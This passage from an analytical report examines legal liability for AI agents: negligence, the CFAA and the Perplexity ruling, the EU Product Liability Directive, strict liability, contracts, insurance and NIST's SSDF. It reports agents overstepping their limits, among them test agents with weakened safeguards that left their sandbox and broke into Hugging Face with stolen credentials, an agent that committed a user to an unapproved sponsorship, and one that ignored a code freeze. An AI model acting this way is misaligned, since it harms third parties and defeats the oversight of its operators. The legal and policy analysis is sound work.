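Yao takes one example from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved spending that much. Yao would therefore look first at whoever let the agent make financial commitments without a spending limit or a request for approval. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent a general power to make contracts.

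The contractor comparison is weaker than it looks, because the rule protects a contractor's customer while still letting the victim sue the contractor. A victim cannot sue an AI agent and may struggle to identify or reach its developer. The comparison also gives users some reason to issue vague instructions and approve as little as possible. Ayres and Balkin's principle is better here, since someone who uses an agent in dealings that affect other people should have to take the same care as someone who uses a human assistant.

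Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers, which requires confirmation before high-risk acts, clear signs of uncertainty, repeated checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court could treat missing or self-serving logs as evidence against the company that controlled them. Judges could check whether these features were present without understanding how the model works, although they would also need to ask whether the features were effective. The logging rule is the most useful part because it would help claimants like the photographer, who need evidence that the defendant holds.

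### Computer-crime law and uninstructed acts

Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. It also punishes anyone who intentionally gains such access and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues see this as a plausible route to liability for a company that switches off a capable model's safeguards but leaves the model connected to outside networks.

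Under the statute, however, recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) argues that nobody can hack someone negligently. Voss is a software developer, not a lawyer, but that reading follows the statute's wording.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't resolve the difficulty over intent, because both involved deliberate access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction. Robert Morris had not meant to cause the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim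 that Porsche had damaged customers' cars with a remote software update. Porsche had meant to send the update to those cars.

The most important recent ruling on agents and the CFAA concerns who "accesses" a website. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user, and obtained a preliminary order in March 2026 blocking the assistant. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the order on 4 August. According to the court's account, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, so it relies on both the user and the company. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court held that, on these facts, the user accessed Amazon, not the AI tool. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win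 its CFAA claim, and the case went back to the lower court, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation, and left open the possibility that a developer could control an agent closely enough to be the one gaining access. The ruling also came before any trial. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

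OpenAI could cite the decision to argue that supplying an agent is not the same as accessing whatever the agent reaches. But OpenAI also set the task for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so it was in the user's position as well as Perplexity's. More importantly, Comet's users wanted to visit Amazon, while nobody at OpenAI sent the agents to Hugging Face, and the ruling does not address agents that choose their own targets.

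### Whether prosecutors should charge OpenAI

The case for prosecution starts with the intrusion's close resemblance to an ordinary crime. Above the Law's *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* compares OpenAI's account with the elements of the CFAA. The agents entered protected computers without permission, used stolen credentials, took information and forced Hugging Face to rebuild machines and hire specialists. They also appeared to seek that access deliberately. If a court adopted Gervais and Nay's approach, it might treat this purpose as intent and attribute it to OpenAI. No statute or ruling yet allows that under the CFAA, and a criminal court should be reluctant to create such a rule, because defendants are entitled to know beforehand what the law forbids.

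Prosecutors could instead focus on what people at OpenAI knew. Voss points to a paper that researchers, including some from OpenAI, published in May on ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the incident. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 of the test's targets, but 90 did not count because it had used a different weakness from the one assigned. When the researchers restored the model's normal safety filters, the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of runs and blocked every attempted exploit. OpenAI still ran its July tests with weaker safeguards, and by then it also had its own warnings from May and June.

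Two legal doctrines could help build a case from such knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the bank's own. This suits OpenAI's situation, since the May team and the June responders each knew something that the leaders in July did not. But their combined knowledge was that agents had been reaching the internet, which does not amount to an intention to enter another company's systems. LASST, the non-profit law group suing OpenAI, alleges wilful blindness, the other doctrine, which covers people who believe that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. The published record suggests poor communication more than deliberate avoidance, although internal messages could change that.

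Supporters of prosecution can also appeal to fairness. Prosecutors charged Aaron Swartz, a young programmer, with 13 felonies for downloading academic articles he was entitled to read. Voss imagines someone who tells a bot to make as much money as possible and escapes punishment when it robs a bank. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new crime. Voss reads it as aimed at people who deliberately use agents for this purpose.

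The main argument against prosecution is the lack of intent. The law usually attributes criminal intent to a company through an employee, and no employee is known to have wanted this intrusion. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose argument Voss reports, adds that AI models are neither people nor employees, so a company is not liable for their acts in the way it usually is for an employee's. He illustrates the limits of employer liability with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents were more like the rough bouncer, since they pursued OpenAI's goal using methods the company had forbidden. If they had been human employees, the company would probably have been liable.

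Above the Law also compares the test to a car maker removing the brakes for a crash test, which is not in itself a crime. Laboratories reduce safeguards to learn what a model can do, and OpenAI had tried to contain these models. The comparison helps OpenAI less given the earlier warnings, because a car maker whose test cars had already left the track would have to improve the barriers before the next run. Failing to do so may well be negligent, but it does not show that anyone intended a crash. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision before they weaken safeguards, because a documented analysis can be an effective defence against a claim of recklessness.

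Uber's 2018 self-driving car crash also suggests that prosecutors look for a person close to the harm. After the test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, prosecutors declined to charge Uber, although investigators found that it had disabled the car's factory emergency braking. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The Hugging Face intrusion had no equivalent of the safety driver, and charging the on-call staff who let a test continue would punish the people with the least control over how OpenAI ran the test.

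On the published facts, a hacking charge looks weak, but a negligence claim by Hugging Face looks much stronger. Weil notes that the usual practical obstacles to such a claim are missing, because the defendant identified itself, described its decision to weaken safeguards and can afford to pay. The claim would probably have to rest on ordinary negligence. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove a violation of the statute, which excludes claims for negligently designed software.

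Legislators could create an offence that better fits the conduct. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990. The Act's basic offence requires a person to intend to gain access that they know is unauthorised, so it may not cover someone who recklessly or negligently releases a dangerous system. In its 2021 *Report on Criminal Liability, Robotics and AI Systems*, a law reform committee of the Singapore Academy of Law considered, as one option, copying workplace-safety law and requiring those responsible for an AI system to take all reasonably practicable measures against harm. Prosecutors would then have to prove a failure to take precautions, but not that anyone intended the harm. A trial of OpenAI under such a law would focus on its decision to restart the tests in July.

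## Liability without fault, and who finally pays

A negligence claim fails if everyone was careful, and the photographer whose pictures the clean-up agent deleted would then bear the loss herself. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product, however much care it took. European law extends this rule to software from December 2026, while American courts and legislators are still debating whether to do the same. After a company compensates the victim, contracts and insurance move the loss between companies, often towards the business that put the agent to work.

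### One claim under the European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from 9 December). The old rules still govern earlier products, but an earlier agent may come under the new rules if its maker later changes it substantially, for instance by installing a model that creates new dangers.

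Suppose the hosting company is in Portugal, built its clean-up agent on an American developer's model and first used it in January 2027. The agent deletes a folder where Inês, a retired teacher, kept her only copy of 20 years of family photographs. Inês has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her a kind of damage the Directive covers, but not that anyone was careless. The Directive covers the destruction of private data.

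The hosting company never sold the agent, but the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Inês can also sue the model developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. When both are liable, she can collect the whole sum from either, and they can settle their shares between themselves. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the Directive also allows claims against importers, authorised representatives and, as a last resort, fulfilment companies. Fulfilment companies will seldom be liable for an agent, because the Directive defines them by services such as warehousing and packaging.

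If the hosting company had bought a finished agent and only switched it on, it would not be a manufacturer. It would become one if it put its own brand on the agent, or substantially modified it and then used it. This is awkward, because the deployer's choice of permissions is often what went wrong.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), address agents almost directly. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, and it cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. Under this rule, Matthias's lift manufacturer could no longer argue that a machine that learns by trial and error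 has to make some errors. If the hosting company argued that an agent that wrongly deletes one folder in 5,000 runs is safer than a tired administrator, Inês would probably still win the point, because people who pay for storage expect their files to be kept.

The company holds most of the evidence, but once Inês shows a court that her claim is plausible, the company has to disclose what is relevant, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court can require it to compile new documents and present them in a form she can understand. Several presumptions also help her, although the company may rebut each one.

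| What happens in court | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | The agent was defective |
| Inês shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective |
| Inês shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The agent was defective |
| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
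| Proof is excessively difficult, but Inês shows that a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

According to the recitals, the rule about mandatory safety requirements applies when a product lacks a logging function that the law requires. A claimant also does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. This matters because methods for tracing an agent's failure to a single step are still unreliable.

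The model developer could escape liability by proving that the hosting company's design, such as its wide permissions, made the agent defective. The hosting company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the agent. That defence should fail if the court treats the defect as a general tendency to delete the wrong files, which the industry already knows about. The hosting company cannot argue that the defect arose only after release if software it still controlled caused it.

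Inês's claim would survive even if an outsider's hidden instruction had triggered the deletion, because the manufacturer owes the full amount when a defect and a third party's act together cause damage. Under the English statement on negligence, by contrast, a bad actor's misuse usually relieves the developer and deployer of liability. A court could reduce Inês's award for her own carelessness, and the company would certainly cite the missing backup as evidence of it.

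She may still not receive much. The Directive guarantees compensation for material losses, such as a data-recovery specialist's bill, but whether she gets anything for photographs that had only sentimental value depends on national law. If the specialist charges €1,500 and recovers nothing, she may be awarded only that fee.

### Harms the Directive leaves out

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
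| Inês's family photographs | Yes | Private data |
| The photographer's pictures | No | She used the data for work |
| A laptop for home and work, ruined by an agent | Yes | Only property with exclusively professional use is outside |
| Hugging Face's clean-up costs | No | Only natural persons can claim |
| The overpayment for 40 lamps | No | A company's purely financial loss |
| The lost place in a gym class | No | No injury, damaged property or lost data |
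| An agent's smear piece about a developer | Rarely | Only if it causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

The Directive covers damage to a laptop used partly for work, but not to files on it that have any professional use. According to the recitals, the stricter rule for data is meant to prevent an excessive number of lawsuits. Bare source code is not a product, so the Directive does not apply to faulty code that a coding agent merely hands to an engineer. It can apply once a company puts the finished program into service.

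The Directive will miss much of the harm, because businesses use agents to handle other businesses' data and money. It also does not cover consumers' financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will be responsible for any money it loses. American rules on electronic payments already hold customers responsible for transfers by a person they gave access to, until they tell the bank to stop allowing those transfers. It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a person under these rules.

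The AI Liability Directive, a companion law the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of these claimants. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because it thought governments were unlikely to agree.

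Members of the European Parliament resumed the argument a year later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called the withdrawal a mistake, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act lets regulators fine companies and does not compensate Hugging Face or the photographer. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new liability act to cover testing and development as well. That would address a gap, since the Hugging Face intrusion involved a prototype that OpenAI had never put on the market.

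### Products and bills in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. The leading ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 the judge let her product claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged supplier of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

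The reasoning should suit agents at least as well as chatbots, because it is hard to describe deleting a folder as expressing an idea. But product liability may not cover an agent that a company uses only internally. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists internal deployment and open-source release among the limits of product liability law. In many states, a claimant who alleges a bad design must also show that a reasonable safer one existed, which brings back much of the argument about whether the maker took enough care. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. This would avoid the problem because makers are liable for manufacturing defects regardless of care, but a claimant would still need to find the flawed data and connect it to the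 harm.

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. In Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that safety is best guaranteed when creators are liable for what they build. This policy works only if victims have a law to sue under. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who doubts that OpenAI committed a crime, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody would be liable. In October the White House told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, but such an instruction does not give victims a claim for damages.

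Members of Congress have proposed different liability rules. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' hacking capabilities, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI lacked reasonable limits. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, so OpenAI's precautions would be no defence. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law.

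Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act concerns evidence more than compensation. It would require agents for consumers to have documented permission that the user can limit and revoke, and to keep records of their actions. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan proposal for civil and criminal liability that would cover users of advanced AI as well as its makers.

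### The case for strict liability

Many legal systems already make the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the injuries it causes, whatever precautions they took. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) uses the example of a tiger. American law applies a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) would extend this rule to advanced AI, because no developer can completely remove the risk to other people's computer systems.

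Even when the hosting company keeps deleted folders for 30 days, its agent still loses a customer's archive once a century on average. Each loss costs $40,000, so the expected loss is $400 a year. Among 1,000 similar companies, about ten customers a year would lose $40,000 each, and negligence law would leave them with the whole loss because every company had been careful. Under strict liability, each company would expect to pay $400 a year, which it could easily add to its prices.

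Strict liability also affects whether a company uses an agent at all, because a company that pays for all the harm has to weigh it against the agent's benefits. An agent that saves only $300 a year in staff time is not worth using if it causes more than $300 a year in harm. A court hearing a negligence claim would probably not make that comparison. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with a car crash, where courts look at whether the driver was drunk or speeding and not at whether the benefits of driving a heavy SUV justified the extra danger.

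Some proposals cover only disasters. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make developers of the largest models strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove a defect. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it could exclude a dangerous model that was trained more efficiently. No agent incident described so far, including the Hugging Face intrusion, is known to have come near these levels of harm.

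### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard draw on medieval English law for a broader scheme. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them (Farrar, 2026, *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*).

A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian. One example is New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly said that employers could take a share of workers' tips. The city remains responsible for correcting it and compensating anyone harmed. Systems that help decide which emergency patients to treat first are like pit bulls because they need closer regulation but still have an owner to sue. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed is fairly harmless and nobody controls every copy, so it is like a fox, which medieval communities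 tolerated. Dangerous systems that no one controls, such as agents that earn their own money and create further agents, are like wolves, which those communities tried to eliminate.

The scheme shows that compensation rules work only while somebody owns the agent. Once an agent has no owner, it is more useful to ask how to stop it. But the Harvard group seems wrong to treat the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf problem. OpenAI built those agents, ran them on its own equipment, admitted they were its own and could switch them off. They were dangerous dogs that had escaped, and calling them wolves would make it easier for an owner to deny responsibility by saying it had lost control.

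Another English common law rule fits the case better. It made the keeper of a normally tame animal strictly liable once he knew that this particular animal was dangerous. By analogy, a company might avoid liability by proving reasonable care until it learns that its agents tend to leave their test environment, and be strictly liable after that. OpenAI staff had seen agents do this in May.

### Objections and replies

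Strict liability may discourage useful work. Suppose an agent that finds security flaws earns its developer $5 million, saves strangers $20 million in prevented break-ins and accidentally causes $8 million of damage. Society is better off with the agent, but a developer that must pay for all the damage loses $3 million and withdraws it. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that American courts will not impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. This objection is much weaker for something like the clean-up agent, whose benefits go almost entirely to a company and its paying customers.

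Open-weight models are harder to deal with because a developer that publishes a model cannot recall it or supervise its users. Kahn lists damage to open-source development among the possible drawbacks of strict liability. The Future of Life Institute would nevertheless make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release. The European Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. This division is sensible for ordinary harm because the company that builds the product chooses what the agent can access. After a catastrophe, however, it may leave victims with a claim against a firm too small to compensate them. A rule that applied only to developers who keep control of their models would also encourage them to give up that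 control.

Victims can prevent some losses too. Inês could have bought a backup drive, and Hugging Face had flaws in its own systems. Victims would have less reason to take precautions if somebody else always paid. Reducing the award for a victim's own carelessness, as the Directive allows, mostly answers this objection to liability without fault. The objection does not apply to the gym-goer, who could not have done anything to protect a place on somebody else's waiting list.

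Ramakrishnan raises the more troubling problem that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Hugging Face could not identify its attacker until OpenAI came forward. A company that was automatically liable for the harm would have had more reason to stay quiet, so strict liability needs to come with a duty to report and a serious penalty for concealment.

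The essay *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should* argues against strict liability and predicts that it will struggle to gain support. That prediction looks doubtful now that a member of Congress has drafted a bill and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a similar framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. However, Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on AI catastrophes in Illinois.

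Courts could also take a middle course. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone. Ramakrishnan would similarly let a jury hear a negligence case without further proof of carelessness when a model is plainly less safe than people legitimately expect. The photographer could then rely on the deletion itself, and the company would have to explain its precautions. This would help with many everyday accidents, and judges could adopt it without new legislation. But she would still get nothing if the jury decided the company had been careful, and strict liability is fairer for strangers who had no chance to protect themselves.

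### How contracts move the loss

Under the Directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, but companies can still agree among themselves who finally pays. The Future of Life Institute complains that large developers use such agreements to push liability onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or repair a model.

OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited each side's total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The customer also had to cover third parties' claims related to "Customer Applications", meaning products the customer built on OpenAI's service. In return, OpenAI promised to cover claims that its service infringed somebody's intellectual property, but that promise did not extend to harm such as an agent deleting a folder.

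Suppose the hosting company pays a developer $6,000 a year under similar terms, and the photographer wins $40,000. If she sued the hosting company, it could recover at most $6,000 from the developer, and only by proving that the developer had broken the contract. If she sued the developer, the developer could require the hosting company to reimburse it. The hosting company loses at least $34,000 either way, even if the model partly caused the harm. A large bank could negotiate better terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard ones.

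Individual users have little protection either. OpenAI's American consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever was greater. A person whose agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship overnight would recover very little under such a cap.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability, but only for catastrophes. There is a good case for similarly limiting such contracts for everyday losses. A deployer should pay for harm caused by the permissions it gave the agent, but requiring it to insure the developer against faults in a model it cannot inspect makes little sense.

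### What insurers cover and exclude

The hosting company would next turn to its insurer. The standard American general liability policy covers injuries to outsiders and damage to their property, but it would not pay for the archive because it does not count electronic data as tangible property. The company would need cyber insurance or professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in the services a business sells.

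Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, released optional AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI.

| Policy or clause | Effect on a claim about an agent |
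|---|---|
| Verisk form CG 40 47 | Removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and defamation "arising out of" generative AI |
| Verisk form CG 40 48 | Removes only the cover for defamation and similar wrongs |
| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Removes professional and directors' liability cover for claims over almost any use of AI |
| Coalition's AI endorsement (2024) | Confirms cyber cover when AI causes a security failure in the policyholder's systems |
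| Armilla's policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London (2025) | Pays for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected |

American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer might refuse a claim even when the main cause was an engineer's careless grant of access. Armilla's policy has a different limitation. If the clean-up agent has always deleted a wanted folder once in every 5,000 runs, the insurer could argue that the latest deletion was expected performance.

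Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They can afford a $40,000 loss at one hosting company because most of their other customers will not have one in the same week. But Staufer and colleagues found that most agents share a few underlying models. If a faulty update led agents at 10,000 companies to delete the wrong folder, the losses would total $400 million, all at once. The law is also unsettled. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question.

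The developers may not have enough insurance either. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the property damage threshold for a catastrophe in the Future of Life Institute's bill. OpenAI might be able to pay the rest itself, but smaller companies can fail. Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would also give them a reason to watch one another. Careful companies would object to paying for a reckless competitor, but without some shared fund, the victims of a bankrupt developer would bear the losses themselves.

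Some insurers inspect an agent before they agree to cover it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. A deployer that wants cover has to produce evidence of its controls before any accident, whereas negligence law requires that evidence only after somebody has sued.

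## NIST's Secure Software Development Framework applied to agents, practice by practice

Insurers, customers and courts that want evidence of a company's controls have to decide which ones to ask about. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is an obvious starting point for software security in the United States. It covers how a company makes software, so it is better suited to a coding agent that writes a program than to an agent that is itself the program.

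The SSDF has four groups of practices. NIST (2022) published the current version, 1.1, and a draft of version 1.2 would add seven tasks.

| Group | Aim | Tasks in version 1.1 | Added in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | Get people, processes and tools ready | 13 | 3 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | Prevent tampering and unauthorised access | 4 | 4 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Release software with few vulnerabilities | 16 | 0 |
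| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | Find and fix the flaws that remain, and stop them recurring | 9 | 0 |

Each practice has one or more tasks, and NIST gives examples of how to carry out each one. Practice PW.7 covers reviewing human-readable code. One of its tasks, PW.7.2, is to check code against the organisation's own security standards and record any problems. NIST's examples for this task include peer review, checklists and automated scanning. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) states that no example is compulsory, and it leaves each organisation to define terms such as "qualified person".

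### Whether version 1.2 is final

According to NIST (2025), Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 required NIST to update the SSDF and work with industry to show how to apply it. NIST published the draft of version 1.2 on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. NIST slides listed 31 March 2026 as the deadline for the final text.

Version 1.2 of the SSDF appears to be still a draft, although sources disagree. NIST's project page, updated on 13 April 2026, two weeks after the deadline, still gave version 1.1 as the final version. The version of its guide to applying the SSDF that NIST released for comment on 24 September also left the two practices that the 1.2 draft adds out of its analysis. An undated glossary entry from Comply Defense, a website about security rules for government suppliers, describes version 1.2 as released, but Comply Defense may have mistaken the draft's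 publication for the final release.

The delay makes little difference for agents because none of the draft's tasks mentions AI. The new practices cover continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable updates (PS.4), and most of the other changes are to examples and references. Cycode's *SSDF 1.2 changes ahead*, a security vendor's blog post, says the draft should not feel like a "pivot" to companies that already follow version 1.1.

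NIST instead deals with coding agents in its guide *Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations (DevSecOps) Practices* (2025), SP 1800-44, which began as a short draft written with 14 technology companies. In March, Kerman, Ogata and colleagues (2026) released the first part of a live version, which NIST updates as it builds working examples. The guide is a demonstration rather than a standard, and NIST was taking comments on it until 9 November.

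### One change written by a coding agent

Suppose the web-hosting company asks a coding agent to add a button that lets customers download their backups. The agent writes the code, adds an open-source package for compressing files, and writes tests, which all pass. But the code fetches whichever backup matches the number in the web address, without checking that it belongs to the customer asking for it. A customer who changes 4107 to 4108 in the address gets another customer's files.

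Human programmers make this mistake too, so practices designed for them ought to help. How much each practice helps depends on whether it concerns the code or the person writing it. The wording in this table comes from the draft of version 1.2 of the framework.

| Practice or task | Wording that assumes a person | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| PO.2.1, roles and code owners | "a group of individuals or a team as the code owner" | Carries over if people remain the owners |
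| PO.2.2, role-based training | "all personnel with responsibilities that contribute to secure development" | Fails for the agent; still applies to staff |
| PO.2.3, leadership | "a single leader" | Carries over |
| PO.5, development environments | "Minimize direct human access to toolchain systems" | Needs reinterpreting |
| PS.1, access to code | "accountability to the individual account" | Needs reinterpreting |
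| PS.3, archives and provenance | None that matters here | Carries over, but needs extra records |
| PW.5, secure coding | "Have the developer review their own human-readable code" | Rules for code carry over; self-review needs reinterpreting |
| PW.7, code review | "a person looks directly at the code to find issues" | Carries over, but does not guarantee a human reader |
| PW.8, testing | None | Carries over if the agent does not control the tests |
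| RV.3, root causes | "a wiki that developers can access and search" | Needs reinterpreting |

### Owners, training and release

Under PO.2.1, the hosting company would name a team as owner of the code for its customer website. That team is responsible for the backup button whether a person or an agent wrote it. The agent should not be an owner. When responsibilities change, NIST suggests confirming that the people affected "understand the changes and agree to follow them". An agent can generate text agreeing to anything, but it bears no consequences for breaking the agreement, and its next run may start with no record of it.

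Training is the practice that most clearly fails when applied to agents. The company could send a new programmer on a course about access control. With an agent, it can instead provide written security rules and run a test, asking for 50 features that need an ownership check and counting how many lack one. This fits one of NIST's examples for PO.2.2, measuring how well training works, but the results may no longer hold when the supplier changes the model. Training also helps with accountability in a way that testing an agent does not. If a trained programmer leaves out the check, the company can show that she knew the rule and ask her why she broke it.

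People who work with the agent still need training, though in different skills. An engineer who used to write code now has to judge code somebody else's model wrote and decide which permissions the agent should have.

PO.2.3 is the most useful of these tasks for accountability. NIST's example is to appoint a leader, such as a senior executive, who is responsible for the whole development process and accountable for releasing software. This person answers for releasing the backup button, even though an agent wrote it. However, the appointment is only an example under a task about management's commitment to security, and the example also allows a leadership team, so a company can follow the SSDF without naming any one person.

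The example also lets the leader delegate responsibilities, without specifying that the delegate must be a person. NIST is stricter in the guide, where it says that automated controls should "support, not replace, manual release authorization". If the hosting company let its agent release code whenever the tests passed, it would depart from the guide, though arguably not from the SSDF.

### Development environments

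PO.5 calls for separating the environments where a company builds and tests software from the live systems its customers use. Its examples include restricting internet access, giving each machine only the permissions it needs, and monitoring activity. These measures work on an agent because they do not rely on it following instructions. After its agent ignored Lemkin's code freeze, Replit separated its development databases from live ones, which is the kind of measure PO.5 describes.

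In one example, NIST recommends minimising "direct human access" to systems such as those that turn source code into a finished program. This is good advice when people are replaced by a script that repeats fixed steps. A coding agent is also automated, but nobody can be sure what it will do next. A company that followed the example literally could take access away from its engineers, give it to an agent, and end up less secure. Limiting direct access for both agents and people would be more sensible.

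Login rules need adapting too. NIST suggests multi-factor authentication for development machines, which usually means confirming a login on a phone or with a physical key. If an engineer logs in at nine and an agent works in her session until six, the check shows only that she was there at nine, so the agent needs its own delegated credentials.

### Code access and provenance

PS.1 already allows for software that changes code, because it limits access to authorised "personnel, tools, and services". The difficulty is deciding whose account an agent should use. NIST's examples include tracking each change to an individual account and having the code owner approve changes made by others. If the agent works through the account of the engineer who owns the website's code, the history lists her as the author of the backup button, and the approval rule may not apply because the change appears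 to be her own. Giving the agent a separate account solves both problems, as long as the company also records who set the task.

Under PS.3, the company keeps a copy of each release and a record of its components, often in a list called a software bill of materials. The list would include the compression package, so if somebody later finds a flaw in that package, the company can see which of its products are affected. An ordinary list would not show that an agent wrote the backup code, or which model the agent used.

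NIST's definition of provenance can cover this information, since provenance may include the "personnel and processes" that changed a component. But the SSDF does not specifically recommend recording it. The company should therefore keep the model version, instructions and approvals from the agent's log with each release. In the guide, NIST says that organisations need ways to trace models and modifications, and that identifying where AI is in use is challenging. The project does not cover AI bills of materials, which would extend the ingredients list to models.

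### Writing, reviewing and testing the code

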